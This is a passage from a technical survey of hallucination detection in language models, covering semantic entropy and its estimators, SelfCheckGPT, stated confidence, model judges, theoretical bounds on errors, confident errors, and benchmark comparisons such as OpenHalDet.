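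SelfCheckGPT's developers tested it on GPT-3's passages about real people, after marking the false sentences by hand. It had a higher PR-AUC for detecting those sentences than scores based on token probabilities. When a sentence gives a person's birthplace, a newly generated biography used to check it may not mention one. A variant that looks for contradictions will ignore the omission, while one that looks for matching words may count it against the sentence.

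### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn and colleagues, gives one score to a set of short answers. The tester samples several answers to the question, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "He was born in Paris" and "He was born in France" go in separate groups because the first entails the second, but the second doesn't entail the first.

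The tester has to include the question in this check. "Paris" on its own is not a statement, so it entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as the full sentence. An NLI model or a general-purpose language model can run the check. The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If it finds no match, it starts a new group.

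Next, the tester adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group c and computes the entropy over groups:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x)$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model replies "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Combining the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

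Ten samples do not include everything the model could have written, so the tester has to estimate the sum, and the two main papers do this differently. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1 and then apply the formula above. Kuhn and colleagues take the unweighted average of the groups' negative log-probabilities, which would make the Paris example 1.20 instead of 0.33. Scores from the two versions are therefore on different scales, and a threshold chosen for one does not suit the other.

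### Counting answers instead of adding probabilities

Both versions need token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a discrete version that needs only text, because it replaces each group's probability with the group's share of the samples.

Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib's target ten times, with six answers saying G12C, three saying G12D and one naming another protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

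$$-(0.6\log 0.6+0.3\log 0.3+0.1\log 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90\ \text{nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and ten samples can give at most 2.30 nats. Weighting the answers by their token probabilities would change the result somewhat. If the length-normalised probabilities were 0.9 for each of the six G12C answers, 0.6 for each of the three G12D answers and 0.3 for the last answer, the groups' shares would be 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, and the entropy would be 0.71 nats.

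Papers list the method under different access levels because it has two versions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed* (2026) classes the original as gray-box because it weights groups by likelihood, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan use the discrete version and call it black-box. The choice of version seems to matter little for accuracy. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions assign nearly identical probabilities to the groups on average. Token probabilities helped mainly when a small sample happened to include a very rare answer, because they gave that answer less weight.

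Both versions score the question rather than a particular answer, a distinction Kang and colleagues make in their survey. The sotorasib question gets 0.90 whether the user received the majority answer or the least common one. A detector that reports the share of samples agreeing with the user's answer would give 60% in the first case and 10% in the second. This distinction matters little if the user's answer was generated at a low temperature, since it will then usually belong to the largest group.

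### The 2024 *Nature* study

Semantic entropy became the standard baseline after Farquhar and colleagues published their test in *Nature* in 2024. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on each of the five datasets. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two sizes of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. They used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers entailed each other.

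| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and labelled examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the answers without grouping | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

The comparison with ungrouped entropy is the most informative because the two methods differ mainly in grouping. Grouping improved AUROC by 0.10, which is good evidence that variation in wording had been hiding much of the signal. The discrete version did about as well as the standard one. Results were stable across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81.

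The probe could have been stronger. It was a logistic regression trained on only 400 questions per dataset, while Azaria and Mitchell had trained SAPLMA on several thousand statements. Its score fell further when the training questions came from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive with more capable models. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

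A second experiment tested longer answers. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers extracted 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Regenerating a sentence and comparing the versions did not work well, because the new sentence might be about a different part of the person's life. For each claim, a model therefore wrote six questions that the claim could have answered, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy over the new answers and the original claim, then averaged it over the questions. This gave a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, when the system withheld the most suspicious 20% of claims, accuracy on the rest was slightly higher with P(True). The experiment shows that the approach can work on longer text, but with only 45 false claims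 from one model, it gives only a rough estimate of how well.

### Too few samples

Discrete semantic entropy tends to be too low when there are few samples, because small samples miss rare answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The true entropy is 0.33, but five samples will miss the rarer answer 59% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be 0. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages 0.22 with five samples and 0.27 with ten. The shortfall can be much larger when there are many possible answers, since five samples can never give an entropy above 1.61.

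McCabe and colleagues measured this on four datasets and five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The true entropy is unknown, so they used the entropy of 100 samples, weighted by token probabilities, instead. The discrete version with ten samples was too low on average. Its errors were largest on BioASQ, where the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.68, a typical error of about 1.3 nats on a scale that ends at 2.30.

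Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The "semantic alphabet size" is the number of different meanings the model could produce. If n samples fall into k groups, and f₁ of those groups contain only one answer, the Good-Turing estimate of this number is

$$\widehat{|S|}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Many groups with a single member suggest that further sampling would turn up more. For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, the estimate is 30/9, or 3.33 meanings, so the sample has covered an estimated 90% of them. The corrected entropy multiplies each group's share p by this coverage C, and divides each term by the probability that the group would appear in the sample at all:

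$$\hat H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{C p_i\log(C p_i)}{1-(1-C p_i)^n},\qquad C=\frac{k}{\widehat{|S|}}$$

This raises the entropy in the example from 0.90 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues improve the estimate by computing a second alphabet size from the entailment probabilities and using the larger of the two. For every model and dataset, their version had the smallest error of the three discrete estimates they compared, and it cut the BioASQ error for Llama 3.1 8B from 1.68 to 0.80. It can be too high when a very rare answer appears early, as it was on three questions for one model.

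A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily make a better detector, because AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked, and an underestimate can leave that ranking unchanged. McCabe and colleagues found that their corrected entropy detected errors better than the plain version. But when *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction on GPT-5.4, AUROC changed by less than 0.03 on each of seven datasets. One likely reason is that the samples for a question often fell into a single group, in which case the Good-Turing estimate of the number of meanings is still one.

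The number of samples needed also depends on the task. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) found that the entropy of GPT-4o's solutions to 175 programming problems rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty, then grew much more slowly. Short factual answers usually vary less than programs, so ten samples are more reasonable for trivia questions.

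A tester with token probabilities can use fewer samples. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use these probabilities to set a minimum probability for each meaning. If a single sampled answer has a probability of 0.95, its meaning must have at least that probability, so the entropy must be low. With one sample, the discrete version provides no information because its entropy is always 0. Ciosek and colleagues also keep sampling until their estimate is precise enough, which gives harder questions more samples. On average, they needed 59% as many samples to match the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' method. But their method needs a small separate dataset to estimate how many meanings questions typically have.

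### Temperature

Sampling at a lower temperature makes a model look more certain. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and is sampled ten times. At temperature 1, all ten samples give the likelier answer 11% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the likelier answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all ten samples give it 55% of the time. *HACK* (2025) found the same effect in Mistral models, where more hallucinations appeared certain at 0.5 than at 1.

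Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at a sampling temperature of 0.5, because higher temperatures made the samples more varied but also less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to sampling details. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) also reports small differences for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA. Between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.816 and 0.826, while SelfCheckGPT's rose from 0.842 to 0.874. The best temperature probably depends on the model and the detector, so a fair comparison should tune it for each detector on questions not used in the comparison.

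### Errors in the grouping

Semantic entropy also depends on grouping the answers correctly. If the entailment model wrongly separates two answers with the same meaning, the entropy goes up. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998", and the method put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. If ten equivalent answers are split six to four, the entropy is 0.67 instead of 0. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such splitting is a particular problem for the short answers in TriviaQA.

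Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model against 300 hand-labelled examples and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. McCabe and colleagues used a harder test, in which a person grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers to their questions with several right answers by meaning. Their NLI model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs when the answers had several meanings and 89% when the person saw only one. In the one-meaning cases, every disagreement must have been a pair that the model wrongly separated. Wrongly separating answers raises the entropy, while small samples lower it, so the two errors may partly cancel out. The comparison with 100 samples could not detect this because it did not check whether the groups were right.

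The opposite mistake, merging answers that differ, can hide an error completely. This is a particular risk when testers group answers by embedding similarity, which may miss a small but important difference, such as G12C versus G12D. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, report only a limited loss in performance from replacing entailment with embeddings. Pawar and colleagues got less encouraging results when they grouped answers whose embeddings were closer than a set threshold. On GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the models they tested, between 39% and 99% of wrongly answered questions, depending on the dataset, had all their samples in one group.

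Newer models repeating their mistakes probably explains only part of this. The same study tried a score that uses the similarities between answers directly, without sorting the answers into groups. On a set of financial summaries with easily confused names, this score reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy. On handwritten cheques it reached 0.77, compared with 0.50. The samples for these two datasets must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping discarded. On two other datasets the ungrouped score reached only 0.54 and 0.55, so the problem there is probably in the samples themselves.

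### Stated confidence

Asking the model how confident it is takes far less computation than comparing repeated answers. The tester can request a percentage along with the answer, or ask a follow-up question. In one version that Bouchard and Chauhan describe, the model rates its answer as correct, uncertain or incorrect, and the tester converts the rating to 1, 0.5 or 0.

Yes-or-no replies leave many answers with tied scores. Suppose a model labels 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones "correct", and the rest "incorrect". More than half of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer are then tied, and the AUROC is 0.65. Ties handicapped the simplest baseline in the biography experiment, where GPT-4 gave a single yes or no. Asking ten times and counting the replies gives a finer score but removes most of the saving.

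A percentage has more possible values, but it is still generated text and may not be calibrated. The model may also assign high confidence to its own errors, as Kadavath and colleagues found with P(True). Stated confidence can still be useful as a probability. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* reports that semantic entropy ranks answers well but gives only a coarse estimate of the probability that an answer is right, especially compared with a model whose stated confidence is already well calibrated.

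### A second model as judge

The tester can also give the question and answer to another model and ask whether the answer is correct. Unlike the LLM judge that produces correctness labels, this judge is not given the reference answer, so it must rely on its training or on reasoning. If it learned the same misconception from similar training data, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. Bouchard and Chauhan cite work in which a panel of smaller models gave better judgments than a single large judge and showed less of this bias.

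In Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, scores from repeated answers and from token probabilities consistently did better than judges. That result depends on which models did the judging. A judge that knows more than the tested model can catch an error that the tested model repeats every time, which resampling would miss. Some detectors combine the two approaches. BSDetector, for example, takes a weighted average of the agreement between samples and the model's rating of its own answer.

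### Cost per question

The table gives the number of calls beyond the one that produced the answer, assuming ten samples.

| Detector | Access | Extra calls to the tested model | Calls to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | Text | 10 | None |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 10 | Up to 10 comparisons per sentence, depending on the variant |
| Semantic entropy, original | Token probabilities | 10 | 9 to 45 comparisons, each with up to two calls |
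| Semantic entropy, discrete | Text | 10 | 9 to 45 comparisons, each with up to two calls |
| Stated confidence | Text | None or 1 | None |
| Judge | Text | None | 1 per judge |

Semantic entropy needs nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ. The groups of 6, 3 and 1 take between 12 and 22, depending on the order of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used an NLI model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that comparing a pair took less time than generating one token with the main model. If a commercial model such as GPT-3.5 does the comparisons, a question could need up to 90 additional paid calls. Long answers cost even more. In the biography experiment, GPT-4 generated 18 new answers for each claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims, in addition to the calls for writing the questions and comparing the answers.

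## Errors made with confidence: theory and experiments

Sampling more answers does not help detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The frequency of these confident errors limits how well any uncertainty-based detector can perform. In theory, they should be fairly rare in a model trained only to predict text, and more common after the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this, but the share of confident errors varies considerably with the questions and the prompt.

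### Why models make errors at all

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) relate the errors a model makes in writing answers to the errors it would make in judging them. As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A detector that compares repeated answers would easily catch this error.

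The theory covers base models, which have gone through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, but no later training. It assumes that every statement in that text is true. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. A tester draws half of a test set from the training text and the other half evenly from E, then uses the model as a classifier: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

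$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\cdot(\text{misclassification rate})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. It should normally be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

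The factor of 2 comes from counting the classifier's mistakes. If it accepts k false statements, the model generates each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds at least k/|E| to the error rate. The same statements add only k/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate, because false statements make up half of the test set. If the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up a share q of the training text, a calibrated model assigns about q of its probability to statements below the 1/|E| threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of this probability, at most 1/|E| each, so most of it goes to false ones.

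A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier gets 20% of cases wrong, a calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 39% of the time.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. For these, the error rate should be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, which lowers the guaranteed minimum in this example to about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

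Multiple-choice questions with one right answer among C options have a simpler bound. The error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that a model of that type can reach at any threshold. If no threshold does better than a coin toss, the bound for four options is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 75%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

None of this limits how well a detector can work. The classifier in the proof resembles a sequence-probability detector, but it has to separate training text from random false statements, whereas researchers usually test detectors on the model's own answers. A model could memorise every birthday in its training data and give all 365 dates equal probability for anyone else. It would get nearly every unfamiliar birthday wrong, but ten sampled answers would nearly all differ, so semantic entropy would flag these errors almost perfectly.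 The bound also describes an average over prompts distributed as in training, so it does not predict the error rate on a few hundred questions chosen for their difficulty. Finally, it applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

The confident errors that detectors miss probably come mostly from causes that the proof does not cover. Training text contains false statements, and models copy them. Later training can also reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model to score well on them is training it to guess. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected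 score only when the model's confidence is above 90%.

### Learning from true statements only

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a program could learn to detect hallucinations at all. In its model, the detector receives an endless list of true statements that eventually includes every true statement. The detector also has a collection of candidate sets, one of which is the set of all true statements, and it can check whether the language model can produce a given statement. After each new item, the detector guesses whether the language model ever hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

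Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a program could identify the true candidate set from the same list. Learning theorists have studied that problem, called language identification, since the 1960s, and it is unsolvable for most collections. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), it is impossible even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a program with fixed memory can recognise.

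A small example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or just those from 1 to some unknown n, and the language model can produce any number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly. The true set might be just {1}, in which case the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually guess that it does. The adversary then repeats 2 until the detector makes that guess again, then 3, and so on. The adversary eventually lists every whole number, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does. Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each candidate set holds the multiples of one number, but this seems to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the set.

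Detection becomes possible for every collection if the list contains every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector waits for a statement labelled false that the language model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labelled errors are essential, and they see this as support for training with human feedback.

These results are weak evidence about actual detectors. The successful method does not generalise, because it recognises a false statement only after receiving that same statement with its label. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes, and the paper leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether some of the labels may be wrong. The impossibility result also differs from a benchmark test, since it concerns a single verdict on the whole model, with no prompts and no deadline, whereas a benchmark scores a finite list of answers and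 gives credit for any useful ranking. The detector in the proof can check whether the model is able to produce a statement, but not how often it does. Semantic entropy depends on that frequency, so its success without labelled errors does not contradict the theorem.

### Why an answer's frequency can match its accuracy

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why this frequency should be informative. They draw 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% confidence, the largest group's answer is right 70% of the time.

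Pretraining should calibrate a model's probabilities over meanings, even though it only teaches the model to predict tokens. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives one meaning a probability of 70%, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The average loss for predicting whether the right answer has that meaning is then 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 60%, across all wordings of that meaning, would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

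The model can make this adjustment token by token only if it can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its own reply is to have that meaning. It does not need to predict which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. Experiments and weaker proofs support the rest of the argument, that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

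The experiments included over 650 runs, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SimpleQA (hard factual questions) and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. The researchers also tested the condition directly by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Across 15 combinations of model size and answer style, models were better calibrated when the add-on could learn their distribution.

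Instruction tuning often breaks this calibration, usually by making the model overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example conversations were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third had been further trained with direct preference optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This result is consistent with the theory, because direct preference optimisation does not minimise the prediction loss on which the argument depends.

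Step-by-step reasoning causes a different problem, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. Base models that reasoned through GSM8K's word problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak lead over the others. For example, if 60% of the attempts at every problem reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers, confidence is 60% and accuracy is 100%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder competition problems, so a threshold set on one kind of problem may fail on another.

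Detectors that read a single reply also have trouble with reasoning, because once a model has written a chain of steps ending in 42, the token "42" is close to certain as the final answer, whether or not the steps were sound. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* likewise reports that step-by-step prompting weakens the signals detectors use. Sampling several complete chains avoids this problem but takes much more compute.

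A perfectly calibrated model can still make many confident errors. Suppose it answers 900 questions with 95% confidence and 100 with 40% confidence. It will make 45 errors on the first set and 60 on the second, so 43% of its errors come with 95% confidence. Calibration holds only for questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions.

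### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge could not explain. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again inside a different prompt. In one version, the user writes like a child who needs help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob, the less clever of two friends, tries to pass a test. For the questions that the model now got wrong, they measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy.

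Errors counted as certain if they fell on the "certain" side of the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of each. In the detailed Mistral results, between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 behaved similarly. With the child prompt, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability above 0.5 for the base version of Mistral 7B and above 0.9 for the instruction-tuned version. This fits the finding that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. The errors of Gemma 2 27B were as certain as those of the smaller 9B model, or slightly more so.

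Any certainty threshold will leave some errors above it, so the confident errors could have been noise. To check, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under the two prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error under either prompt did so under both. Randomly chosen, equally large sets of errors overlapped by under 4%. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, against 3% for random sets. Some questions therefore seem to produce confident errors repeatedly.

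The researchers wanted prompts that would produce errors on questions the models could answer, so the 10% to 40% range is not an estimate for normal use. The Bob prompt may also lead the model to play a mediocre student, in which case a confident wrong answer comes partly from following the prompt. But the study left out all cases where the model confidently gives a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. Pawar and colleagues' counts of wrong answers without any disagreement include such cases, but also some that result from faulty grouping.

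### Questions with several right answers

The opposite failure occurs when a correct answer looks uncertain. If a question has four right answers and a model gives each a quarter of the time, its semantic entropy is 1.39. A model that gives one right answer and three wrong ones equally often gets the same score. The answers are distributed the same way in both cases, so a better entropy estimate would not separate them.

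*MAQA* (2024) compares its test set of questions with multiple answers to AmbigQA, whose questions are ambiguously worded. AUROC fell on both when the researchers moved from questions with one answer to questions with several, but it fell much more on MAQA's world-knowledge questions. The researchers suggest that most of AmbigQA's questions still call for a single answer. Vague wording may therefore be less of a problem for detectors than clear questions with many right answers.

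Models do not vary their answers in proportion to how many answers are valid. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten requests for random outcomes, such as flipping a coin or drawing a bingo ball. Each request was run five times without any mention of fairness or randomness and five times with wording such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every reply was a valid outcome, but both models said "heads" in all ten coin flips and rolled a four in all ten dice throws. Without the word "fair", GPT-4.1 gave its roll a probability of about 0.96 instead of one in six. In each set of five bingo draws, GPT-4.1 drew five different balls. A detector that compares samples would give the coin flip the lowest possible risk score and the bingo draw the highest, although neither reply can be false.

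### Errors of knowledge and errors against a supplied text

Whether uncertainty reveals an error also depends on what the answer is supposed to agree with. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on three open models, Mistral 7B Instruct and two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, using four tasks. In RAGTruth, the model works from a supplied text, and human annotators marked anything the text did not support. The other three tasks supply no text. In PreciseWikiQA the model answers with short facts from Wikipedia, in LongWiki it writes long factual answers, and in NonExistentRefusal it is questioned about invented things and should say that they are unknown. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

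| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| P(True), basic | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Semantic entropy was useful for short facts but worse than chance for errors against a supplied text. These tasks differ in answer length as well as type of error. RAGTruth responses average 194 tokens, while the reference answers in PreciseWikiQA average about six. Long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing, so most samples end up in groups of their own whether or not they contain errors. On LongWiki, which also has long answers but tests knowledge, semantic entropy scored 0.54. Length therefore probably explains a good part of the drop from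 0.68 on short facts, and the type of error may explain some of the rest.

Length also distorts the other results on RAGTruth, because longer responses have more room for errors. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with at least one unsupported passage rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest fifth. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.75 for that model, higher than any of the uncertainty scores, but it was barely better than chance among responses of similar length.

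The ranking of the 46 scores changed almost completely from one task to another, even for the same model. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is informative only under certain conditions and that nobody should treat any of these scores as a universal hallucination detector. However, the models are old and weak. They got 86% to 93% of the scored PreciseWikiQA answers wrong, and Llama 2 7B recognised only 72 of the 2,000 invented things as unknown. A stronger model would make fewer of these errors, and uncertainty scores might detect a different share of them.

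Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, made a similar comparison using only question answering, so the results should depend less on long answers. They tested six newer open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used PreciseWikiQA and questions about invented things to test for errors of knowledge. To test for errors against a supplied text, they used passages that contradict known facts, passages that contradict themselves, and SQuAD v2, where half of the questions have no answer in the passage. Semantic entropy worked for errors of knowledge but generally failed for errors against the text. A score based on the model's attention to the input did better on errors against the text.

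One of their examples suggests why. A passage states that Google was founded in 2001, and the model replies 1998. The reply is true, but it counts as an error because the task was to follow the passage. If the model has learned the real date well, it will probably reply 1998 every time, and a score based on disagreement between replies will rate the answer as safe. Many of the other test questions have no answer in the passage, so the right response is to decline to answer. The test therefore mixes two kinds of error, contradicting the passage and failing to notice that it lacks the answer, and a detector may handle one better than the other.

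### The value of catching unstable errors

When a model has learned a false date from its training text just as it would have learned the true one, no measure of uncertainty can distinguish the error from a right answer. Uncertainty can reveal a guess, for example when the model gives a rarely mentioned birthday that it never learned, or when a calculation comes out differently on each attempt.

A detector that misses repeated errors can still be very useful. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong and repeats 10 of the wrong answers every time, which is 40% of its errors and the top of the range that Simhi and colleagues found. If the other 15 wrong answers vary and all the right ones are stable, a detector that flags disagreement has an AUROC of 0.80. Withholding the flagged answers leaves 85, of which 10 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 25% to 12%. Real results would be less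 clear-cut because right answers vary too. Simhi and colleagues found many correct but uncertain answers, and the detector would also withhold some of these.

Users may mistake the remaining answers for verified ones, though about one in eight is wrong in this example. Finding these errors requires information from outside the model, such as a reliable source.

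## Side-by-side comparisons on open-ended questions

Two papers can report different scores for the same detector because they used different questions, models, prompts or labels. A side-by-side benchmark removes most of these differences by running many detectors on the same stored answers. In one large recent benchmark, small classifiers trained on hidden states did best, but unlike most of the other detectors, they learned from labelled answers. On trivia questions, a detector that needed only text and no labels came very close to them.

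### Averages over eight datasets

The *OpenHalDet* benchmark covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets. Li and colleagues used four main models, two from Meta's Llama family (3 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (8 and 14 billion), and ran a smaller set of tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. All detectors that compare repeated answers used the same five samples per question, generated at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the researchers excluded abstentions.

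The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for two of the models. PRISM is a probe like SAPLMA, but it reads hidden states produced under a prompt meant to make them better reflect whether the answer is true. "Self-evaluation" is the benchmark's version of P(True), and the SelfCheckGPT row shows results for the variant that checks for contradictions.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
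|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 |

These averages mix very different tests. Of the eight datasets, two are multiple-choice and four include a passage that the answer should agree with. Only TriviaQA and TruthfulQA have open-ended questions without a passage.

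HotpotQA, one of the eight datasets, also seems to have had a tiny test set for Qwen3 8B. Every HotpotQA score for that model is a whole or half multiple of 1/64. AUROC is the share of pairs of a wrong and a right answer that a detector ranks correctly, with ties counting as half, so there were probably only 64 such pairs, for example from eight wrong and eight right answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same dataset provided 996 test answers. Self-evaluation scored 0.97 on HotpotQA for Qwen3 8B, and PRISM scored 0.66. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation's average for that model falls to 0.74 and PRISM's rises to 0.75, which reverses their order in the table.

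### TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

The next table takes the results for each dataset from the benchmark's appendix and averages them over the four main models. MIND is another classifier trained on hidden states. Its input is the last token's state together with the average state over the whole answer.

| Detector | Access | Trained on correctness labels | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Hidden states | Yes | 0.88 | 0.77 |
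| PRISM | Hidden states | Yes | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Yes | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | No | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | Token probabilities | No | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | No | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | Text | No | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states | No | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | No | 0.73 | 0.57 |
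| Stated confidence | Text | No | 0.70 | 0.65 |

On TriviaQA, the gap between the best probe and SelfCheckGPT was only 0.02, and on Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT had the highest score of any detector, 0.92. On TruthfulQA, the three probes beat every untrained detector on every model, usually by a wide margin. Models tend to repeat common misconceptions, but a probe can learn from labelled examples which answers are likely to be wrong, even if it only learns to recognise the kind of question.

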